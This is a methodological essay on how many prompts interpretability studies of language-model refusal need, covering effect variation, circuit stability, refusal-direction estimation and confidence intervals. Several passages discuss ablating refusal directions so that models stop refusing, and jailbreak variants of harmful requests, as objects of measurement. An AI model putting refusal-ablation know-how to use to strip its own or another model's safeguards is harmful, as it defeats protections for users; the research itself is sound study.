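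The larger Anthropic study attributed Haiku's refusal of a direct request about making a dangerous device to features that represented making the device. In *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) examined a lightly disguised request on the same topic. Haiku refused this request too, but those features did not seem to drive the refusal. When they changed the request into a harmless one about the same device, Haiku still refused. One additional prompt was enough to show that the original explanation did not cover every refusal on the topic, although the graph did not show what had caused the new refusal.

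Small samples also have a respected place in psychology. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend studies that take many measurements from a few people. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner and Hermann Ebbinghaus derived laws of perception and forgetting largely from experiments on themselves, and those laws have held up for more than a century. Papers on vision still often report data from two or three observers. Smith and Little acknowledge that such successes do not prove that every small study is reliable.

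Their main argument is that each person in such a study is a separate replication of the experiment. To illustrate this, they simulated four people, each with 400 response times in each of four conditions, and varied how many of the four showed a particular effect. When all four showed it, a standard analysis of the group average nearly always detected it. When even one person lacked it, the detection rate fell to about 30%. Analyzing each person separately usually showed correctly whether that person had the effect.

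An average over prompts can also hide two different mechanisms, which a researcher may notice by examining a few prompts individually.

*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (2019) argues that small studies usually miss real effects, and that when they find one, it is often because the sample happens to exaggerate it. Even an exactly computed patching effect can mislead in this way, because researchers are more likely to write about the prompt with the most striking effect than about a typical one.

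### When the defence applies to refusal

The comparison with psychology depends on what corresponds to a person. If the model does, then prompts correspond to trials, and psychologists who use small samples run many trials. *Urgency enforces stimulus-driven action across spatial and numerical cognitive control tasks* describes experiments with only five or six people, each of whom completed 5,940 trials. The equivalent for refusal would be a few models tested on thousands of prompts. This supports examining only two or three models, as many recent studies do, but not using only two or three prompts.

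The comparison is closer if each prompt takes the place of a person. Psychologists need hundreds of trials per person because human responses are noisy, whereas one patched run is enough to measure a logit effect. It remains uncertain whether other prompts behave the same way. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* describes how researchers who use small samples treat each individual as a separate experiment and replicate it by adding more individuals. On this view, a study of one prompt is an unreplicated experiment.

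Smith and Little attribute the success of small samples in vision science to precise measurement, theories that make detailed predictions, and close agreement between observers. Refusal experiments can have the first two. The bleach study, for example, predicted more than the loss of a refusal, and three interventions produced three different replies that were consistent with the graph.

Agreement between prompts is harder to assume. Vision researchers get consistent results across people partly by using practised observers and adjusting the stimulus to each person's sensitivity. Nobody has shown that refusals are similarly uniform, and results so far give reason to doubt it. The list of important heads in Llama-2 changed with the sentence template, and the three borderline prompts had no top-ranked features in common. A large effect that appears on a few very different prompts gives a researcher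 some reason to expect it on others, but she cannot quantify that expectation without random sampling.

Disagreement between a few cases can still be useful. Smith and Little describe a 1980 study of 12 people in which no existing model of decision-making fitted everyone. Work on the question paused, but researchers later developed better models. Similarly, a prompt on which an intervention fails may point to a second refusal mechanism.

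Smith and Little recommend larger samples when the aim is to estimate a property of a population. In refusal research, such properties include how much an ablation lowers the refusal rate and what share of refusals depends on a given direction.

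## How much does an effect vary from prompt to prompt?

The number of prompts a researcher needs depends on how much the effect varies from prompt to prompt. If ablating a component lowered the refusal score by 5 on every refused prompt, one prompt would be enough to learn its effect on the whole population, but a researcher could learn very little from one prompt if the effect ranged from 0 to 10.

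The effect is a random variable over prompts, with a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how far a typical prompt's effect is from the mean. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a component's effects average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the coefficient is 0.5. These numbers don't determine the shape of the distribution. The effects in this example could form a single hump around 4, or half of them could equal 2 and the other half 6.

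### Exact and approximate effects

Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They studied its edges, the connections that carry information from one component to another. On each prompt, they replaced the value of one edge at a time with its value from an altered version of the prompt.

They used two standard tasks. In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a drink to" with the name "Ann". In the greater-than task, it completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1741 to 17" with a number above 41. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. These effects are exact, so the variation comes from real differences between prompts and their altered counterparts.

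Measuring effects exactly takes a lot of compute, because the model has to run twice for every edge and every prompt. Researchers often approximate them by multiplying the gradient of the output by the change a patch would make to the activation. This would be accurate if the output changed linearly with the activation, but it usually doesn't. When Méloux and colleagues approximated the effects this way, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

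They could afford exact effects only for GPT-2 small. Their evidence about larger models comes from approximations, which mix real variation with approximation error.

### From variation to a number of prompts

The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, n. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side. If the researcher wants it to extend no further than a chosen fraction of the mean, which is the relative error, she needs:

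n = (1.96 × coefficient of variation / relative error)²

If the coefficient of variation is 0.5, estimating the mean effect to within 10% at 95% confidence requires (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.1)² = 96.04 prompts, which rounds up to 97.

| Coefficient of variation | Prompts for 20% error | Prompts for 10% error | Prompts for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 97 | 385 |
| 1 | 97 | 385 | 1,537 |
| 2 | 385 | 1,537 | 6,147 |

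Doubling the coefficient has the same cost as halving the error, since either one quadruples the number of prompts.

The approximation needs more prompts but much less computation. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so exact effects on 97 prompts take about 6.3 million runs of the model. The simplest gradient method takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, or 1,155 passes for 385 prompts. However, Méloux and colleagues found that its average scores were generally lower than the exact ones. Using more prompts makes the estimate of the approximate mean more precise but doesn't correct this difference.

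Like the bound for an unbroken run of successes, the formula assumes independent random prompts. The researcher must also already know the coefficient, usually from a pilot sample. If a component's mean effect is close to zero, the coefficient becomes very large and the formula stops being useful, so she should choose an absolute error instead, such as half a logit. The formula also applies only to one component chosen in advance. Ranking thousands of edges is harder, because two edges with mean effects of 1.00 and 0.95 can easily swap places when each has an error of 10%, and the circuit may change as a result.

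### When the average describes no prompt

Even a precise average can hide two mechanisms, and so can a circuit built from averages. In an invented example, a researcher ablates three attention heads, one at a time, on 100 refused prompts, half phrased as questions and half as commands. The table shows how far the refusal score falls.

| Head | Each question | Each command | Average | Coefficient of variation |
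|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Head A's average effect is 4, but no prompt has an effect of 4. With 385 prompts from the same mixture, the confidence interval would run from about 3.6 to 4.4, and no prompt's effect would fall inside it. If 80% of the prompts were questions, the average would rise to 6.4, even though the head would work the same way.

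If the researcher includes all three heads in "the refusal circuit", it will account for refusals of both questions and commands, even though no single prompt uses all three.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately produced the same situation in real models. They mixed prompts from two tasks in equal parts and extracted one circuit from the mixture. To score a circuit's faithfulness, they disabled everything outside it and measured how much of the model's behaviour remained, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

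One mixture combined addition with a task in which the model recalls which object is in which box. The results for Llama-3.1 8B were:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. The mixed circuit shares 28% of its edges with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the box circuit, while 2% appear in neither. A high faithfulness score on a mixed set of prompts is therefore no evidence that the model handles them all the same way.

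Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts before averaging. They score every edge on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and extract a circuit from each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses, which they test by checking whether each circuit also works on the other clusters.

### Does rewording a prompt change the circuit?

Real prompt sets usually mix several wordings of one task, and findings differ on how much this matters. The studies mostly compare circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

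The most extreme result comes from Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They took 1,000 prompts in several sentence templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt. When GPT-2 small chose between singular and plural verbs, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. In one case, they patched a circuit found on one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can be worded in countless ways.

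Méloux and colleagues found much less change. When they paraphrased the prompts and repeated the extraction, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.80. The index ranged from 0.64, for Llama-3.2 1B on the greater-than task, to 0.89, for GPT-2 small on the name task. Paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling the original prompts did.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced one circuit per prompt on the name task, using 15 wordings and both orders of the two names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits grouped by name order but not clearly by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they grouped by wording. Even the same component can work differently across groups. One attention head in GPT-2 small passed on the answer for both name orders but relied on different signals from earlier components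 in each.

| Study | Task | Difference between prompts | Prompts behind each circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Verb agreement | Sentence template | One | Almost no overlap between two groups |
| Méloux and colleagues | Names, years | Paraphrase | A whole dataset | Average overlap of 0.80 |
| Franco and colleagues | Names | Name order and wording | One | Groups by name order in one model and by wording in another |
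| Rai and colleagues | Names, boxes, addition, sequences | Syntax, complexity or subject matter | 600 | Median overlap of 0.45 to 0.55, depending on whether circuits transferred |

Differences in study design explain some of the disagreement. The near-zero overlap comes from the verb agreement task, which Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase because its prompts were too simple. Their overlap of 0.89 on the name task in GPT-2 small fits Franco and colleagues' finding that wording mattered little on that task.

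Averaging also hides differences that single-prompt circuits reveal. In the invented example, two datasets with the same mixture of questions and commands would both produce the circuit A, B and C, so their overlap would be 1. Circuits from one question and one command would share only head C, so their overlap would be one third. A mixed dataset can therefore produce a stable circuit even when the circuits for individual prompts differ greatly.

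Variation also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in each of six tasks and identified the parts that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the other main component of a layer), these common parts made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. When the parts were individual neurons, the figure was 3.9%. The high figure partly reflects the many heads and blocks that were common to every task, and ablating the circuit for an unrelated task did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own.

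### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits can differ because the model processes the prompts differently, or because the extraction method chose differently among interchangeable edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these explanations.

Researchers gave five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, random words in which an earlier sequence began to repeat. The models had to copy the word that came next. The task was the same in all five conditions, but the words differed. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, from rare to common, and the fifth sampled words in proportion to their natural frequency. The researchers extracted a circuit three times for each model and condition, with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

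Circuits from different word-frequency conditions had an average overlap of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Overlap between circuits from the same condition was only 0.013 to 0.032 higher, so most of the difference between circuits was not due to word frequency.

The researchers then tested what the differing edges did. They started with the edges common to all five conditions (the common core) and added those found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81–97% as much as in their own, whereas specialised edges should have helped mainly in their own. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuit.

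The researchers checked whether their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in the six models that used separate components for each rule. A smaller experiment on verb agreement gave the same pattern as the copying task.

This result is limited by the main transfer test, which could miss advantages below roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. The method also assigns each edge one importance for all token positions, so it could miss specialisation at particular positions. Some complete circuits also transferred poorly. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of the circuits for common words.

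The study changed the words of the prompts but not their structure, which is its most important detail for the disagreement over paraphrasing. Rai and colleagues applied a similar transfer test to changes in structure. They made 32 variants of four tasks and checked, for 136 pairs of variants across three models, whether each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. All nine pairs from a sequence-copying task transferred in both directions, which agrees with the Pythia result. The seven pairs that failed in both directions came from the name and box tasks.

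Overlap predicted transfer poorly in that experiment. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. Wu and colleagues found much lower overlap, near zero, but this would still be stronger evidence of separate mechanisms if they had systematically tested each group's circuits on the other group.

Whether to average over mixed prompts therefore depends on a transfer test. If the circuits found on two groups of prompts work equally well on both groups, pooling the groups is reasonable and helps to separate stable edges from accidental ones. If they don't, the researcher should report a separate effect for each group and each group's share of the target population.

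### Scores that exaggerate the variation

Some variation comes from the way researchers define the score. Wu and colleagues examined a common measure of how badly a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on a prompt:

unfaithfulness = |1 − circuit's effect / full model's effect|

Suppose that changing "book" to "books" shifts the full model's preference towards a plural verb by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.40. The unfaithfulness is the difference between these shifts divided by the model's shift, which is 0.2. On another prompt, the shifts are 0.01 for the model and 0.11 for the circuit, so the unfaithfulness is 10. The difference is 0.10 on both prompts, but the second score is fifty times as high because the model's shift is so much smaller.

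In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found prompts with unfaithfulness scores as high as 20, while most prompts from the same template scored close to zero. The extreme scores usually occurred where the full model's effect was tiny. When the researchers measured the plain difference between circuit and model, prompts with tiny effects tended to have the smallest errors. Dividing by a tiny effect explains only part of the high scores, however, because importance was also spread more evenly over the edges on prompts with weak effects, so a circuit of fixed size captured a smaller share of it.

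The same problem can arise in refusal experiments. In the breakfast example, the patch shifted the refusal score by 5 out of a possible 7, or 71%. On a borderline pair whose scores are only 0.2 apart, a shift of 1 counts as 500%. These percentages average 286%, mostly because of the borderline pair. Dividing the total shift by the total possible shift gives 6 out of 7.2, or 83%. A researcher can avoid much of this problem by reporting effects in logits and dividing only after averaging.

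### How much do refusal effects vary?

The circuit comparisons above come mostly from tasks about grammar, names and numbers, in which one word or token is correct. Refusals can be worded in many ways and may have more varied causes, so a coefficient of variation from GPT-2 small is only a rough starting point for planning a refusal study.

Research on steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to encourage some behaviour, suggests that effects vary widely from prompt to prompt. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that in many of its datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering increased the desired behaviour on average but decreased it in 29–43% of samples. These experiments covered many behaviours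 rather than focusing on refusal.

No refusal study discussed here publishes the full distribution of a component's causal effects across prompts. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) comes closest, plotting each component's interquartile range across prompts for how closely its output aligns with the refusal direction. But a component can align with that direction without having much effect on the reply.

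Sometimes a reader can estimate the spread from a published interval. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, ablated a set of edges in Qwen2.5 7B on 64 harmful prompts, which sharply reduced the model's tendency to refuse. They then restored only the component of the activations along the refusal direction at layer 15. This recovered 94.2% of the average drop, with a 95% interval from 90.7% to 97.6%. Multiplying half the interval's width by the square root of 64 and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard deviation of roughly 14 percentage points between prompts.

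That is a small spread, but its shape is unknown, which matters for a claim about nearly all refusals. Recovery might vary slightly from prompt to prompt, or it might be nearly complete on most prompts and absent on one or two. Both patterns would produce about the same standard deviation.

When the outcome is yes or no, the average effect is usually a value that no single prompt can have. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that activating a set of features made Gemma-2 9B refuse 8 of 50 harmless prompts, while activating random features caused no refusals in 150 trials. The average effect is 16 percentage points, but each prompt either changed to a refusal or did not. The other 42 may have moved towards refusal without reaching it, which only a continuous score such as a logit difference would show. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) combines 40 pairs of prompts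 into a map of how often patching each location triggers a refusal. The map does not show whether the same pairs respond at every location.

Selecting prompts by outcome can hide variation completely. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, looked for the edges through which a refusal direction acts, using only prompts on which steering had changed the outcome. This makes sense for studying how successful steering works, but an average over those prompts excludes the failures. If an intervention has an effect of 8 on 70 prompts and none on 30, the average is 8 among the successes and 5.6 overall.

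Similarly worded prompts can produce different behaviour. In *ADAG* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rate ranged from 0% to 88.5% across about 150 variants of one harmful request. Variation between kinds of refusal may be even greater, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes geometrically distinct refusal directions.

Researchers who measure refusal in logits already have an effect for each prompt before they average them. They could publish those effects as a histogram, marked by wording and kind of refusal, without running more experiments.

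## How many prompts does it take to estimate a refusal direction?

A refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on refused prompts and on answered prompts, so another sample of prompts from the same population would give a slightly different direction. The size of this sampling error depends on the number of prompts, how much activations vary within each group, and how far apart the two averages are.

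Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles, so a cosine of 0.5 is far above chance, but an estimate with that cosine is still poor because it is 60 degrees off.

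### How sampling error tilts the direction

Let d be the true difference, which is the average activation over all refused prompts in the population minus the average over all answered ones. From n prompts of each class, the researcher obtains d + e, where e is the sampling error. The variance of an average is the variance between prompts divided by n, and the variances of two independent averages add up when she subtracts one from the other. Summing over all the numbers in an activation gives:

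average of |e|² = T / n

Here |e| is the length of the error, and T is the total within-class variance, found by adding up the variance of each number in the activation across both classes.

The error is as likely to point towards d as away from it. If it is spread over many dimensions, almost all of it lies at right angles to d. By Pythagoras' theorem, the estimated difference then has a length of about √(|d|² + T/n). Its cosine with the true direction is |d| divided by that length:

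expected cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + T / (n|d|²))

Apart from n, only the noise ratio T/|d|² matters. It compares the spread within the classes with the distance between them. If the noise ratio is 2, the formula gives:

| Prompts per class | Expected cosine | Angle from the true direction | Refusal component left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 55° | 67% |
| 11 | 0.92 | 23° | 15% |
| 32 | 0.97 | 14° | 6% |
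| 128 | 0.99 | 7° | 2% |

The last column is 1 minus the square of the cosine. It is the fraction of an activation's component along the true direction that remains after the researcher ablates the estimated direction. Once the angle is small, halving it takes about four times as many prompts.

A small sample also makes the estimated difference too long. With a noise ratio of 2, it is about 73% too long with one prompt per class, 9% with 11 and 3% with 32. The extra length comes from estimation error, so adding the raw difference to an activation also pushes the activation in irrelevant directions.

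### What the formula assumes

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove a counterpart to the 1/n rule for concept activation vectors. These are directions for concepts such as "striped", which researchers find by comparing examples of the concept with random examples. When the vector is a difference in means, its total variance equals the total variance of the random examples divided by their number. The theorem treats the concept examples as fixed and assumes that the random examples are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance.

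In a refusal study, the harmful and harmless prompts are usually both samples, so each set adds error to the estimated direction. Harmless prompts are easier to collect, but adding more of them reduces only their share of the error. If the two classes vary equally and a researcher has 32 prompts of each, an unlimited supply of extra harmless prompts would remove only half of the squared error.

Independence is the easiest assumption for refusal studies to break, for instance by building many requests from one sentence template. The formula also treats the layer and token position as fixed, so choosing them by their results introduces another kind of error.

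Wenkmann and Garreau tested the rule on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, with 10 to 300 random examples. The variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/n throughout, but its size depended on the layer and on details such as how they scaled the activations. Enough prompts for one layer may therefore be too few for another.

### How noisy are refusal directions?

Measurements on refusal suggest a noise ratio similar to the 2 used in the example. In Gemma-2 9B, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions estimated from small samples with a reference direction computed from 11,872 refused harmful prompts and 8,048 answered harmless ones. Across 100 draws of 32 prompts per class, the average cosine with the reference was 0.96 and the lowest was 0.90. Solving the formula for the noise ratio gives about 2.7.

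Two independent estimates agree less with each other than with the true direction, because each has its own error. The expected cosine between them is the square of the value in the formula, so two estimates that each have a cosine of 0.96 with the true direction should have a cosine of about 0.92 with each other. The same study reports 0.92 for repeated estimates of this contrast.

Repeated estimates of the direction between harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused and harmless prompts that it answered had a cosine similarity of only 0.77. If these estimates used as many prompts as the estimates comparing harmful with harmless prompts, their noise ratio was about 3.4 times as high, and equal precision would take about 3.4 times as many prompts. One possible reason is that the two classes of harmless prompts lie closer together than harmful and harmless prompts do.

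The researchers also compared samples of 32 prompts drawn from the same dataset or category, and found average cosines from 0.956 to 0.990. The lowest came from CoCoNot as a whole, which mixes five kinds of request a model should not simply comply with. Taken separately, each kind averaged at least 0.975. Some of the high figures are inflated because the categories for hate speech and professional advice held only 50 prompts each, so any two samples of 32 shared at least 14.

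### Eleven prompts per class

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used even fewer prompts in *RAS*, computing each refusal direction from 11 harmless and 11 harmful prompts. Their refusal alignment score measures how closely a model's activations on harmful prompts match a refusal direction from a trusted version of the model. It is meant to identify modified versions whose refusals have weakened.

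To check whether the choice of prompts mattered, they wrote four more sets of the same size and computed a direction from each of the five sets in Llama-3.1 8B. The cosine between directions averaged 0.939 across the ten pairs and ranged from 0.888 to 0.974. If the sets were random samples, this would imply a noise ratio of about 0.7 and a cosine of 0.97 between an estimated direction and the true one.

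But the researchers wrote the sets rather than drawing them at random, so the agreement partly reflects how similarly they wrote them. In the original set, the harmful and harmless prompts also had much the same sentence structure. Matching prompts this way is good practice because anything a pair shares cancels out when the researcher subtracts one activation from the other, so 11 matched pairs can give a more stable direction than 11 unrelated prompts of each class.

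Huang and colleagues then tested each direction on all five sets. The average alignment score was 0.2984 on the set used to extract the direction and 0.2871 on the other four. A direction should score somewhat higher on its own set, because each extraction prompt pulls the average activation towards its own. The advantage was larger for direct harmful requests (0.0164), which were used in extracting the direction, than for jailbreak versions of them (0.0063).

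Another of their experiments varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100, with 1,000 random draws from pools of 200 at most or all sizes. With 11 direct harmful requests, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.018, compared with 0.062 for a single request. The researchers point out that they held the direction fixed and varied only the prompts they scored against it, so this result doesn't show that 11 prompts are enough to estimate a direction.

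### Other behaviours need more

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) varied the number of extraction prompts, though for behaviours other than refusal. The thesis covers 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question gives a pair of prompts, one with the answer that shows the behaviour and one with the answer that does not. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference direction from 500 pairs in Llama-2 7B, then compared it with directions from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets of each size.

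Most datasets exceeded a cosine of 0.90 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly too high because the 500 reference pairs include every subset, so each subset's direction shares some of its error with the reference direction. After correcting for this, a dataset that only just reaches 0.95 with 150 pairs has a cosine of about 0.93 with its true direction and a noise ratio of about 24.

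Datasets on which steering worked better generally needed fewer pairs to converge. Braun also found that steering worked better when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. The formula links the two findings, since closer agreement between pairs means a lower noise ratio.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of prompts per class that a researcher needs for a chosen cosine c:

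n = noise ratio × c² / (1 − c²)

| Example | Noise ratio | Prompts for a cosine of 0.95 | Prompts for a cosine of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written refusal sets, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.7 | 7 | 35 |
| Large pool of refusal prompts, Gemma-2 9B | 2.7 | 25 | 133 |
| Slowly converging behaviour, Llama-2 7B | 24 | 223 | 1,183 |

By this measure, the 128 prompts per class used by Arditi and colleagues are plenty if their noise ratio resembles the one in Gemma.

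A researcher can estimate the noise ratio from prompts she already has. She splits each class in half at random, computes a direction from each half and takes the cosine between them. Suppose she has 32 prompts per class, and the directions from the two halves have a cosine of 0.89. The noise ratio is then 16 × (1/0.89 − 1), or about 2, so the direction from all 32 has an expected cosine of 0.97 with the direction that unlimited prompts would give. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate depend less on any one split.

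### From 32 prompts to 128

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports whether the behaviour a direction produces stays stable when more prompts are used to estimate it. The researchers computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, first from 32 refused prompts per set and then from up to 128. They added each direction to Gemma's activations and measured the refusal rate on 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. Using more prompts changed no refusal rate by more than 4 percentage points.

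This is weaker evidence than it appears. Only four of the 11 sets contained 128 prompts, and the one for hate speech grew only from 32 to 47. The researchers also steered so strongly that, with the 32-prompt directions, the model already refused 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of those it should answer. In six sets both rates were already 100%, and five of those six showed no change.

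A weaker push would have been a more sensitive test. At 30% of that strength, the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 38% to 82% across the 11 directions, so a better estimate could have changed the results. The paper also gives two sets of results for the 32-prompt directions at full strength, which should match but differ by up to 6 points without explanation. Adding prompts changed the results by no more than that. The check also did not cover ablation.

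In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) studied 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1 8B, from punctuation habits to personality traits, and found that the number of examples mattered more at higher steering strengths. Directions from small datasets worked best at low strengths. Those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength increased, and the quality of the replies collapsed at a higher strength than with small datasets. They illustrate this pattern with only one behaviour, a vegan persona, so it is unclear how much the pattern varied among the other 49.

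Sampling error is a likely explanation. At a cosine of 0.92, pushing the activation 10 units along the estimated direction moves it about 4 units at right angles to the true direction. At a cosine of 0.99, the sideways movement is about 1.4 units. A small sideways movement may do little harm, but the movement grows in proportion to the steering strength. Bas and Novak also noticed that the raw differences became shorter as they added examples, which the formula predicts.

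### A precise estimate of the wrong direction

Adding prompts from one source brings the estimate closer to the difference between the averages for that source. If that difference is not the same in the target population, the estimate does not converge to the population's direction, however many prompts the researcher adds from that source.

Suppose the source's true direction has a cosine of 0.70 with the population's, and the noise ratio is 2. With 32 prompts per class, the estimate has an expected cosine of about 0.68 with the population's direction (0.97 × 0.70). This rises to about 0.69 with 128 prompts per class and 0.70 with unlimited prompts. Split-half checks would show high agreement at every sample size, because both halves come from the same source.

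The result was similar in Gemma, where a second reference direction came from XSTest, using 161 harmful prompts that the model refused and 194 harmless ones that it answered. Directions from the large training pool had an average cosine of only 0.70 with this reference, although directions from samples of 32 had a cosine of 0.96 with the pool's own direction. If the two sources had the same true direction and similar noise ratios, sampling error at that sample size would lower the cosine only to about 0.95.

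The choice of answered prompts may account for part of the gap. Many of XSTest's harmless questions contain alarming words, so subtracting their average activation removes some of the effect of the vocabulary they share with harmful prompts. Ordinary harmless prompts rarely contain such words, so subtracting their average may leave a difference that partly reflects vocabulary. A researcher therefore has to choose both sets of prompts to suit her claim.

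Zhao and colleagues built a harm detector using 100 examples of each class, but those examples did not help it with a kind of content missing from them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds that different kinds of refusal have different directions, so a precise estimate of the direction for one kind may be a poor estimate for another.

### Why similar directions can behave differently

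Cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, but the model may be far more sensitive to some than to others. In an invented two-dimensional example, the refusal score rises by 1 for each unit along the first axis and falls by 4 for each unit along the second. Moving one unit in the direction (1, 0) raises the score by 1. The direction (0.97, 0.24) has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with (1, 0), but moving one unit along it raises the score by only 0.01, because the second component lowers the score by 0.96. Real models may rarely be this uneven, but a high cosine similarity does not rule it out.

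A measure that depends on a cut-off can also remain noisy after the direction has become stable. Wenkmann and Garreau used their directions to calculate the share of images in a class for which moving towards a concept would increase the model's score for that class. As they added random examples, the directions kept becoming more stable, but the variance of this share often stopped falling. They attribute this to images on which the direction has almost no effect, since a tiny change in the direction can turn a slight increase into a slight decrease. A refusal rate also depends on a cut-off, so if many prompts are close to the border between refusal and compliance after an ablation, a small change in the direction could alter many replies.

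Braun computed directions from seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a ready-made answer. The directions differed considerably, but their average steering performance was similar.

The distance between the two classes' averages does not reliably predict how well steering works either. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between this distance and steering success. Braun found that better-separated classes were easier to steer, but measured the distance relative to the spread within each class. A large distance between averages may mean little if individual prompts vary just as much.

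A researcher can measure how much the extraction sample affects behaviour by computing directions from several separate samples, ablating each direction while the model answers the same test prompts, and comparing the refusal rates. If the rates range from 2% to 4%, the choice of extraction prompts hardly matters, but if they range from 2% to 30%, an error bar that reflects only the test prompts leaves out most of the uncertainty.

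## How many test prompts are needed to report refusal rates after an ablation?

Suppose a model still refuses 12 of 100 test prompts after an ablation. If the prompts are independent random draws from the target population, a confidence interval gives the range of population refusal rates compatible with that count. The true uncertainty is larger if the prompts are closely related.

### Three intervals for the same result

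The most familiar interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws has a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In 2024, Miller recommended it for language model evaluations. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. For 12 refusals in 100, the standard error is 3.2 points and the interval runs from 5.6% to 18.4%.

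This normal approximation fails near 0% and 100%, and a successful ablation pushes the refusal rate towards 0%. If the model refuses none of 100 prompts, the estimated standard error is zero and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. When the true refusal rate is 2%, this happens in 13% of samples (0.98^100), so the interval misses the true rate at least 13% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

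The Wilson interval avoids this by giving each possible true rate its own standard error. It contains every rate that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed rate. Solving for the limits gives, with p for the observed rate, n for the number of prompts and z = 1.96:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 in 100, this is (0.139 ± 0.067) / 1.038, or 7.0% to 19.8%.

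The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, is 6.4% to 20.0%. The lower limit is the true refusal rate at which only 2.5% of samples would contain 12 or more refusals, and the upper limit is the rate at which only 2.5% would contain 12 or fewer.

| Refusals in 100 | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
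| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.0% to 5.4% |
| 12 | 5.6% to 18.4% | 7.0% to 19.8% | 6.4% to 20.0% |
| 50 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 39.8% to 60.2% |

The limits for zero refusals are slightly above the 3% bound given earlier for an unbroken run, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error on each side. Arditi and colleagues obtained one refusal in 100 for Llama-3 8B, so their data are compatible with a population refusal rate of up to about 5%.

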